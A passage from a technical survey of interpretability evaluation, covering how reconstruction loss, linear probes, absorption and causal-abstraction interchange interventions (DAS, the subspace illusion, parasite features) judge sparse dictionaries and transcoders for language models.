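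The sparsity penalty can favour the wrong dictionary even when every candidate has zero reconstruction error, as it does for the coloured shapes. If blue, red, square and circle are perpendicular directions of length 1, a blue square needs two coefficients of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. With a single unit-length direction for the combination, it needs one coefficient of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Counting active coefficients can instead favour the dictionary with separate colour and shape directions when several colours and shapes are present at once, but neither measure depends on what the later circuits read.

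### When the true dictionary has the higher error

These examples don't show whether reconstruction loss identifies the right variables when the activation vector really is a sparse sum of fixed directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this in *Sparse but Wrong* with artificial data. They built vectors from 50 perpendicular directions in a 100-dimensional space, with 11 features active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the directions exactly. With an L0 of 5, the SAE learned mixtures of features that tend to occur together, and its squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 for the true directions under the same limit.

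A smaller case shows why mixing features lowers the squared error. Let features A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1, and suppose that A is present in three quarters of the inputs that contain B. The dictionary may use only one direction per input, with a coefficient of 1. If that direction is B, the error is 1 whenever A is also present, and averages 0.75. If it is B + ¾A, the error is 1/16 when A is present and 9/16 when it is absent, and averages about 0.19. The mixture cuts the average error by three quarters, but B no longer has a direction of its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the squared error, so an SAE that starts from it will move away during training.

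Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs at many sparsity levels on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and measured the average overlap between each SAE's directions. In the artificial data, this overlap was smallest at the correct L0. In the language models, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers that used only a few coefficients also recognised labelled concepts best with SAEs near that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they may contain mixtures.

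The overlap measure is better at ruling out bad settings than at finding a good one, because in some layers it barely changes over a wide range of L0. More fundamentally, a correct L0 exists only if the activation vector is a sum over a single set of true features, and that assumption fails in the animal example.

### Different features, same error

Making the dictionary bigger lowers the error but doesn't determine which directions belong in it. Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 directions. Squared error fell steadily from 2.72 to 1.14 as the dictionaries grew, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44.

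Some of the extra directions come from feature splitting, in which one feature of a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Leask and colleagues tested whether splitting explained all the extra directions by inserting directions from the 1,536-direction SAE into the 768-direction one. The error should go up if a direction duplicates what the smaller SAE already has, because the sum then counts the same thing twice, and go down if the direction adds something new. They found many directions of both kinds. About 657 of the 1,536 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure".

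So the small dictionaries were incomplete, while many features in the large ones could be split into parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of one of their dictionaries, treating each direction as an activation vector. This second SAE had 2,304 directions and used about four of them to reconstruct each original one. It split the "Einstein" feature into parts such as science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The decomposition explained only 55 per cent of the variance of the directions. Still, no dictionary size gave features that were both complete and indivisible, and the reconstruction error did not show which size to choose.

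Even at a fixed size, reconstruction error hardly constrains which features an SAE learns. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) retrained GPT-2 SAEs on activation vectors stored in compressed form. The fraction of variance unexplained stayed between 0.1355 and 0.1361 for every usable level of compression, but the share of features with a close match in the SAE trained on uncompressed vectors fell from 60.6 to 37.6 per cent. The 60.6 per cent figure is for storing each number in 16 bits instead of 32, a change so slight that one might have expected nearly all the features to have a match.

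Shabalin and Piotrowski found similar instability when they trained transcoders from different random starting points. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, only 9,800 had a strong match in a second training run, and 7,600 of those corresponded to individual neurons. For the other features, circuit diagrams based on two different runs could have quite different nodes.

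### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual scores would look worse for a network without any learned computation. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. One version randomised all the weights, another kept the trained token vectors, and a third used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so the same token got a different vector each time it appeared.

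In many settings, the SAEs for the random networks reconstructed the activation vectors about as well as those for the trained ones. A language model that described the features and then used its descriptions to predict where each feature was active was also about equally accurate for both kinds of network, especially the larger ones. The noise control did much worse on both measures. Low reconstruction error therefore does not show that a dictionary has found anything the network learned.

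One likely reason is that text is sparse, since any particular word is rare, and a random network preserves much of this sparsity. If a vector is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sparse sum of other directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random network can make its inputs look sparser than they were.

The SAEs did, however, pick up a difference between the random and trained networks that the scores did not reflect. Features of the random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, while those of the trained networks became more abstract in later layers. The objection also does not apply to output-based scores such as loss recovered, which is meaningless for a random network because the network predicts badly whether or not an SAE is inserted.

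### The right output by the wrong mechanism

If squared error gives weight to directions the network ignores, an obvious remedy is to train on the output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced the squared error with the KL divergence between the network's original predictions and its predictions with the SAE inserted. They trained only the SAE and kept the network's weights fixed. The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small that increase the cross-entropy loss by similar amounts.

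| Trained to match | L0 | Directions in use | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training on the output cut the number of active features by more than half, which suggests that the ordinary SAE used much of its capacity on things that made little difference to the predictions. But the second SAE also moved the activation vectors in later layers much further from the originals, so it could be getting the right predictions by a different route through the network. Braun and colleagues therefore trained the third SAE to match the later layers as well. It kept most of the gain in sparsity, and its errors in the late layers were close to those of the ordinary SAE.

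One set of nodes can match the model's output better than another while matching its activations worse. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced an MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B with its most active neurons, followed by a trained linear map. This came closer to the original model's predictions than transcoders did, although it left much more of the layer's output unexplained. Adding further terms reduced the unexplained variance without improving the predictions. Some of the neurons' advantage may come from the linear map, which they trained partly on KL divergence, while transcoders normally learn only to match the layer's output. The result with the extra terms is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that some of what transcoders capture doesn't matter to the model's behaviour.

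A further problem is that transcoders can produce the right vector by a method the network does not use. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example. The original layer takes the absolute value of each number in its input, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on sparse random inputs learns these two terms for each number. When Olah made 5 per cent of the training data a single repeated input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, the transcoder developed an extra feature that detects this input and outputs the memorised answer.

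The transcoder's output is correct, and it uses one active feature instead of three, so the penalty is lower. But the original layer processes the three numbers separately and has not memorised anything. A graph built from the transcoder would wrongly show each input influencing all three outputs.

As a remedy, Olah proposes comparing the Jacobians, the tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original layer, each output depends only on its own input, and the memorised answer breaks this pattern. Penalising the difference between the Jacobians removed the memorising feature, though some other features remained slightly wrong. Olah describes the work as preliminary and doubts that an exact match would be desirable in real networks, where a neuron shared by several features adds small effects that a good explanation should leave out.

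Cross-layer transcoders can depart further from the original mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a hand-built network that computes "exactly one of a and b is true, and exactly one of c and d is true". Its first layer checks the two pairs and its second layer combines the results. The trained cross-layer transcoder matched the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without activating any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Transcoders trained separately for each layer did use the second layer.

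The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it increases very little when an active feature writes to one more layer, but a good deal when a new feature activates later in the network. The resulting graph for this network is sparse and its reconstruction is perfect, but it omits a step the network needs to produce its answer.

### Is good reconstruction at least necessary?

Defenders of reconstruction loss usually argue that an explanation can hardly do without good reconstruction, even though good reconstruction is not sufficient. A dictionary that fails to rebuild the activation vector may be missing what a circuit uses. Marks and colleagues represent the missing part with error nodes, which label it but don't explain it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that removing these nodes from the residual stream severely disrupts the model, so the interpretable part of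 the circuit there depends on a part that is not interpretable.

There is also some evidence that better reconstruction goes along with better features. Gao and colleagues found that larger SAEs had lower squared error, did less damage to the model's predictions, and usually recovered known concepts better. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model whose MLP output is, by design, a sparse sum of known vectors. On that model, a transcoder had 3.8 times less error than an SAE, and its vectors were considerably closer to the true ones. These comparisons support using reconstruction to reject poor dictionaries, but they don't address cases like Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, where the sparsity constraint makes the wrong dictionary reconstruct better.

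A complete account needs to preserve only what the later layers use, so strictly it does not have to rebuild the activation vector either. In the three-neuron example, keeping only the direction (1, 2, 2) loses 37 per cent of the variance but does not change the output. The cross-entropy increase and the KL divergence come closer to measuring whether what the later layers use has been preserved, at least on the inputs tested. A graph whose nodes leave the model with a tenth of its effective compute is missing a lot, even if the squared error is small.

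### Three perfect scores for the animals

All three dictionaries in the animal example pass this test because they reconstruct the activations exactly. Replacing the activations with any of these reconstructions leaves the network's output unchanged, so the KL divergence and the increase in cross-entropy are zero, and loss recovered and compute recovered are both 100 per cent.

Only the sparsity term separates the three dictionaries. By L0, the animals are the sparsest, and the attributes are slightly sparser than the combination. The absolute values of the coefficients sum to 1 for the animals, about 5.6 for the attributes and about 3.3 for the combination, so by this measure the combination is sparser than the attributes. The animal dictionary is the sparsest by both measures, but it leaves the size circuit with a thousand edges.

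## Agreement with linear probes

Linear probes can show whether a coefficient tracks a particular concept, which reconstruction loss cannot do because it involves no labels. A researcher collects inputs labelled for a concept (French text and text in other languages, for example), runs the network on them, and trains a linear function to predict the label from the activation vector a at one layer. The usual method, logistic regression, finds a direction p such that p·a tends to be high when the concept is present. The researcher then checks whether the dictionary contains a coefficient that matches the probe, either because its direction points almost the same way as p or because it predicts the same labels.

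K-sparse probing is a common way to compare predictions. The researcher picks the k coefficients that best separate positive examples from negative ones and trains a small classifier on those alone. A high score with k = 1 means that a single node tracks the concept. Probes are relevant to causal graphs because later units in the network also take dot products with the activation vector, so a probe shows what such a unit could receive.

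### Why a coefficient can differ from a reading

Write the dictionary as a matrix D whose columns are the directions fⱼ, each of length 1, and write the coefficients cⱼ on one input as a list z. If the reconstruction is exact, then a = Dz. Taking the dot product of a with every dictionary direction gives

Dᵀa = DᵀDz

and entry i of this list is

fᵢ·a = cᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ cⱼ (fᵢ·fⱼ)

The reading along fᵢ is therefore the coefficient cᵢ plus a contribution from every other active direction that overlaps with fᵢ. In general, the readings match the coefficients only when the active directions are nearly orthogonal to each other and to the inactive ones. For example, if two directions are 60 degrees apart and both have a coefficient of 1, the dictionary rebuilds a exactly, but a unit that reads along either direction receives 1.5.

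A probe can read along a direction other than fᵢ. With two feature directions in a plane, a probe for f₁ can be orthogonal to f₂ and recover c₁ exactly. Doing this for every feature at once requires a matrix of probes P for which PD is the identity. That is impossible when the dictionary D has more directions than the space has dimensions, because the rank of PD cannot exceed the number of dimensions. An SAE's encoder partly gets around this with a threshold that sets small readings to zero.

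In the half-strength animal dictionary, the elephant node has a coefficient of 0.5 when an elephant is present, while a probe and the elephant circuit both give 1. A score that ignores scale would not detect this difference, because the elephant and size coefficients are both half the probe's reading whenever they are active.

### Absorption

Training for sparsity can drive a coefficient away from the probe's reading without any reconstruction error. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved this for pairs of features in which one implies the other, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Let f₁ be the general feature and f₂ the specific one, with perpendicular directions of length 1. When both are present, a = f₁ + f₂. An SAE can use the directions f₁ and f₂ + δf₁, with coefficients 1 − δ and 1:

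(1 − δ) f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The reconstruction is exact for any δ between 0 and 1, and a probe along f₁ always gives 1. But the coefficients add up to 2 − δ, so the sparsity penalty pushes δ towards 1. When δ is 1, the coefficient for "starts with S" is zero on the word "short", and the node for "short" represents both features. If the SAE's directions must have length 1, the sum falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1, so the penalty still favours a larger δ.

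Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained a probe for each letter. One SAE at layer 3 had a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which falls when a classifier misses examples or raises false alarms, was 0.81. But the feature was inactive on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the letter S. The effect almost disappeared when they removed the part of the feature that lay along the probe direction before ablating it.

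In a causal graph, a circuit that uses "starts with S" needs an edge from the S node and another from every word node that has absorbed the letter. The graph for one input may show only one of these edges.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, since it only includes cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature dominates. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) also counted partial absorption and absorption shared among several features in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests applied to over 200 SAEs. Absorption grew worse with dictionary size for every design except Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific features in nested dictionaries and showed only a slight decline. Matryoshka SAEs also had somewhat higher reconstruction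 error, so absorption and reconstruction error rank the designs differently.

A low absorption rate can also mean that the dictionary lacks the concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that in ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the features closest to a letter's probe activated on only 9 to 70 per cent of the words with that letter. No other feature had absorbed the missing words.

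### SAE features compared with probes

If a dictionary's directions match the concepts in a network, they should make those concepts easier to learn from few or unreliable examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with questions like whether an athlete plays basketball or whether one sentence implies another. They trained classifiers on 16 or 128 SAE coefficients from Gemma 2 9B and compared them with five methods that use the activation vector directly, including logistic regression. They scored each classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

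Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each dataset on validation data, once with SAE classifiers among the options and once without. Including them did not improve test performance on average, even when training examples were scarce or mostly of one class. In a direct comparison, logistic regression did better than SAE classifiers when training labels were wrong or the test data had shifted. One SAE feature recognised the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase.

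SAE classifiers beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets. The share rose to 19.6 per cent when the SAE classifiers used each coefficient's maximum over all tokens instead of its value at the last token, and fell to 8.7 per cent when the baselines could use all tokens too.

These results are stronger evidence against using SAEs as classifiers than against using their features as nodes. An SAE computes its coefficients from the activation vector, so they cannot contain any information that is unavailable to a probe on the whole vector. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the network's true features might help only slightly with classification.

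Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested single features, which bears more directly on whether a concept has its own node. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from descriptions a language model wrote for SAE features. Another language model wrote examples, 144 per concept for training. The table gives averages over the four layers. The steering column gives a score from 0 to 2 for how well adding each direction to the model's activations made it write about the concept.

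| Direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples closes about 90% of the detection gap between SAEs and probes. The SAEs usually had a feature that detected the concept well, so most of the gap came from poor feature descriptions.

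Karvonen and colleagues also ran one-coefficient probes on 35 tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a person's profession. All the SAEs beat the raw coordinates of the residual stream, but their scores were so close that the test hardly distinguished the designs. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested partly random SAEs. They fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values, or kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.69 on the probing tasks, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. The third variant still leaves room for learning, because a direction that stays that close to its start can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to the start. Even so, the small gap makes a good probing score weak evidence that training found the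 right directions.

In some cases, no single coefficient matches a good probe. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a probe that combined all 256 dimensions of a physics model's activations to predict errors in estimated particle directions. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.925, while no SAE feature passed the paper's validation tests for that quantity. These results do not establish whether the dictionary missed a real variable or the probe assembled one from several variables that the model uses separately.

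Another version of the test runs the probe on the reconstructed activation vector instead of on individual coefficients. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, gives a two-dimensional example in which two reconstructions have the same squared error and sparsity but distort different coordinates, so each preserves a linear reading that the other damages. Deshpande then trained SAEs on GPT-2 small to preserve linear readings as well as the vector itself, which reduced distortion of the readings by about 11 per cent without increasing reconstruction error. In a similar comparison on a Pythia model, however, probes restricted to a few coefficients did no better. An SAE can therefore preserve more of what a probe reads without giving the concept its own node.

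### Reading a feature and changing it

In AxBench, linear probes detected concepts as well as the difference between class averages did, but steered less than half as well. An example with two vectors shows how this can happen. Let

a = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂, with f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8)

To read c₁ without interference from c₂, a probe needs a direction whose dot product is 1 with f₁ and 0 with f₂. That direction is p = (1, −0.75). But p equals about 1.56f₁ − 0.94f₂, so adding it to the activation vector raises c₁ by 1.56 and lowers c₂ by 0.94. To raise c₁ by 1 and leave c₂ unchanged, one must add f₁ instead.

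The difference between class averages comes closer to f₁. If the concept changes c₁ and is unrelated to c₂, the c₂ terms cancel when we subtract the averages, leaving only a multiple of f₁. This may explain part of the AxBench result, although Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation. An SAE has separate directions for reading, in the encoder, and writing, in the decoder.

The example assumes that later circuits use c₁ and c₂. Suppose instead that one circuit takes the dot product of the activation with f₁, and another takes the dot product with f₂. Adding f₁ now changes the two dot products by 1 and 0.6, while adding p changes the first by 1 and doesn't change the second. The best direction for changing a feature therefore depends on what the later circuits read, and labelled activation vectors don't contain that information.

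Features that detect a concept well can still be good for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched SAE features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They scored the features mainly on how well each feature's activity predicted the tags. For several of the sites, these features steered about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method, did in AxBench, though less well than prompting the model. Dropping a selection step based on the features' effect on the output made little difference. These results show that AxBench's poor steering scores for SAEs depended partly on which features Wu and colleagues chose and how they labelled them. They do not overturn AxBench's ranking, because the concepts and the selection method differ from those in AxBench.

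### Information that is present but unused

A probe can find structure in the data that the network never uses. In the Apollo researchers' example, x and y always fall on a curve. If that curve is y = x², a probe for x² will succeed by reading y, although the network never squares anything. A probe for x + y would also succeed, even if no later unit reads that sum. In that case, requiring the dictionary to have a coefficient for x + y would add a node with no role in the computation.

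One remedy is a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on meaningless labels. They might give each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. If the probe learns these labels as easily as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones shows little more than its ability to memorise. But a control task cannot show whether the network uses the information. The probes for x² and x + y would pass, because the activation vector contains both quantities.

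Researchers can test this more directly by intervening on the activation vector. They remove the probe's direction from the vector, or shift the vector along it, and see whether the output changes. The "short" experiment did this and showed that the model was using the component along the S probe. But an effect on the output doesn't prove that the network reads the probe's exact direction. If a circuit reads along (1, 0), a shift of 1 along the unused direction (0.6, 0.8) still changes its reading by 0.6. The probe's label may also be wrong even if the output changes. Shifting the activation along the "x²" direction will change the output, because the network does use y.

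A missing effect is just as hard to interpret. Chanin and colleagues could not measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B because attention had by then moved the information about the first letter to the end of the prompt. Ablations at the original word had little effect after that layer, although the model had used the information earlier. Interchange interventions are stricter because they require the output to change in the way a hypothesis predicts.

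### The limits of labels

Mistakes in the labels can make a good feature look bad. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that activated on ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in a standard grammar dataset. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from the original for a quarter of them. On those sentences, the SAE feature matched the majority label considerably more often than logistic regression trained on the original labels did. Scoring against the original labels would have counted these matches as errors.

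Researchers can also only train probes for concepts they have thought of and can label. SAEBench uses 35 probing tasks and 26 letters to test dictionaries with up to 65,000 directions, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that such tests examine only a fraction of an SAE's features. AxBench covers more concepts by taking them from descriptions of SAE features, but this leaves out anything the SAE missed or the descriptions got wrong. A network may also use quantities that nobody has named, and probes cannot test whether a dictionary contains them.

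## Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Unlike a probe, which needs only labels, causal abstraction requires a hypothesis about how the network computes its output. The hypothesis is a high-level causal model, a small program that solves the same task as the network and computes each variable from earlier ones. An alignment map connects the program to the network. This map is an invertible function φ that rewrites the activation vector in new coordinates. The researcher assigns a separate group of these coordinates to each variable and may leave some unassigned.

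An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the program on the base input but sets one variable to the value it has on the source input. In the network, they compute the activation vectors for both inputs, apply φ to each, copy the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, apply φ⁻¹ to the result and run the remaining layers. The alignment passes this test if the network and the program give the same output.

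### One swap, step by step

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects. The network receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural program first computes whether w = x and whether y = z, then checks whether the two results agree. The table shows one swap of the first result.

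| Run of the program | w = x | y = z | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, A, B, B | true | true | true |
| Source: C, D, E, F | false | false | true |
| Base, with the first result from the source | false | true | false |

Without an intervention, the network answers "true" on both inputs. If the copied coordinates contained nothing about the first pair, the answer would stay "true". Copying the whole activation vector would also give "true", because that is the answer for the source input. An answer of "false" is therefore evidence that the copied coordinates contain the result of the first comparison but not the second.

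Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the network and the program agree:

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[N(b, s) = H(b, s)]

Here D is a set of base-source pairs (b, s), and N(b, s) and H(b, s) are the outputs of the network and the program after the swap. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues use an even smaller network to show why the choice of coordinates matters. It computes "p and q", where each input is 0 or 1. The network rotates the pair (p, q) by 20 degrees to get the values of two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and outputs "true" if their sum is more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28).

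Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and we replace the base's p with the source's. The program then computes "1 and 1", which is true. In the network, copying h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". If we undo the rotation before the swap, the coordinates are p and q themselves. The swap then produces (1, 1), and rotating back gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the network outputs "true".

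When the nodes are neurons, the network's output after swapping p matches the program's on 15 of the 16 base-source pairs. A network that always answered "false" would already match on 12. In the rotated coordinates, all 16 match.

### Learning the rotation

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns such a rotation from examples. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. Gradient descent then adjusts an orthogonal matrix until swapping those dimensions gives the program's answers, while the network's weights stay fixed. An orthogonal matrix can only rotate or reflect the activation vector, so the variables occupy perpendicular subspaces, which need not line up with neurons.

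On the pairs task, DAS reached an IIA of 100 per cent in the first hidden layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Geiger and colleagues also checked whether the subspace for "w = x" merely stored the objects. They searched it for a smaller subspace that held the identity of w and scored no better than chance, so the network seems to have computed the comparison.

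The same check had a different result for BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. Their program contained a variable for whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". DAS found a subspace for this variable with an IIA of 100 per cent. But that subspace contained a smaller one for the identity of the first word, with an IIA of up to 98 per cent. The larger subspace therefore stored the two words, and BERT did not yet represent the relation between them as a separate quantity. A graph based only on the first search would have included the wrong node.

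This can happen because DAS only compares outputs. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes another way to find where a network stores a program's variables, similarly notes that its search identifies what to change in the network but does not translate activations into the variable's values.

### Any program fits any network

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such limit the test is empty. Any program for a task aligns perfectly with any network, given five assumptions:

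1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activation vectors.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it.
4. The network has room for the program's variables in the right order, with one neuron for each and at least one to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

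These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for randomly initialised transformers, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory when a model has a very large vocabulary, but they cite evidence that language models can in practice produce all their outputs.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Every input has its own activation vector, so a flexible enough map can identify the input, compute the program's variable and store its value in one coordinate, leaving the other coordinates to hold whatever later steps need. After a swap, the inverse map must output an activation vector from which the remaining layers produce the program's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. In effect, the map runs the program and uses the network only to produce the answer.

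Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps, using a reversible neural network as φ. On the pairs task, orthogonal maps scored much worse in the third layer than in the first, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With the flexible map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible map also scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights. For one program, whose only variable was a copy of the first object, IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map still being too small, since the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists but not that training will find it.

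They also tested Pythia language models on sentences like "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave a book to", where the next word should be "Ann". The program has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet the flexible map reached perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size, down to 31 million parameters. These models cannot do the task, which violates the fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. The smallest models aligned less well after training than before, perhaps because their activation vectors had become too similar for the map to separate.

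The maps worked on new sentences, but IIA was low when those sentences used names absent from the map's training data. A map that has memorised how to handle each name should fail this way, so testing on new values is a simple safeguard against memorisation. The theorem remains relevant, because a map could generalise and still perform the program's computation itself.

### What linear maps restore

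An orthogonal map cannot compute whether two names match; it can only pick out a subspace in which the network already encodes the answer. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of orthogonal maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training, and came close to 100 per cent only at the end. An eight-layer flexible map had nearly perfect IIA throughout, even before the model began to master the task around step 3,000. Restricting the map therefore makes IIA depend once again on what the network has learned.

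The restriction assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace. If the network stores one in a more complicated way, a linear map may miss it, but a map flexible enough to find it could also appear to find it in a network that doesn't represent it. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They were inclined to read the results over training as support for linear representations, but could not justify this formally.

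Linear maps can also be misleading, since their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. Geiger and colleagues had already seen something similar with random networks. DAS did no better than chance in small ones, but IIA rose above chance as they made the hidden layer far wider than the 16-dimensional input. A wide layer contains many random directions, and some of them happen to push the output the right way.

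### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a swap along a single direction can mislead. For a direction v of length 1, swapping the reading along v changes the base vector to

a′ = a_b + (v·a_s − v·a_b) v

Suppose the first coordinate of the activation vector is 1 or −1 depending on some feature, but no later layer reads it. The second coordinate controls the output but is 0 on both inputs. Let the source be (1, 0), the base (−1, 0) and v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections onto v are 0.71 and −0.71, so replacing the base's projection with the source's adds (1, 1) to the base and produces (0, 1). The output changes as if the feature controlled it, but only because the swap turned a difference in the unread first coordinate into a change in the second.

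Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the person who receives something. DAS found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had shown that the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They expect the illusion to be common in MLP layers that lie between two parts of a circuit, because many combinations of neurons in such a layer cancel out before they reach the residual stream. They also found a direction that did carry the position information, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They think swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion.

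One could object that the network does represent the feature along v but normally cancels its effect. In the example, swapping along the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 changes the output by −1, and swapping along both directions at once leaves it unchanged. Makelov and colleagues agree that this description is mathematically equivalent but find it implausible, because almost every MLP layer on such a path would then contain a pair of variables that cancel perfectly.

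According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Zhengxuan Wu and several co-authors replied in 2024 that a genuine variable may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. For example, an earlier layer might write a feature along (1, 1) while later layers read only the second coordinate. Swapping along (1, 1) would then change the ignored coordinate too, but the effect would not be illusory. The objection is sound, so an ignored component alone does not prove an illusion. In this example, we can separate the two cases by checking the second coordinate in normal runs, which varies with the feature in the genuine case and stays at 0 in the illusory one.

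That check is not always enough, because the illusion can also arise from directions that are active in normal runs. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. In their 2026 experiments on Pythia-1B, they trained an alignment map for a rule that does not exist in English, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A model can have one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that shifts the verb from "is" to "are". The map linked the two, so swapping the "gender" variable changed the verb.

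Their map was a rotation followed by an arbitrary invertible linear change of just two coordinates. To see why this small extension matters, write a swap under any invertible linear map as

a′ = a_b + (r·a_s − r·a_b) u, with r·u = 1

For a rotation, r and u are the same direction, so a swap must write along the direction it reads. A general linear map allows the two directions to differ. With r = (1, 0.5) and u = (0, 2), for example, a swap reads mostly the first coordinate and writes only to the second. Using only rotations gave a weaker effect in the experiments, but Sutter and colleagues proved that rotations can also produce parasites, under stricter conditions.

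### Neurons, SAE features and learned rotations compared

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses interchange interventions to compare different kinds of nodes. For each variable in a program, a method selects which part of the activation vector to swap. DAS learns its own directions. Other methods train a mask to select from the vector's coordinates, the principal components of the activations (the perpendicular directions along which they vary most), or the features of public SAEs. The simplest baseline swaps the whole vector.

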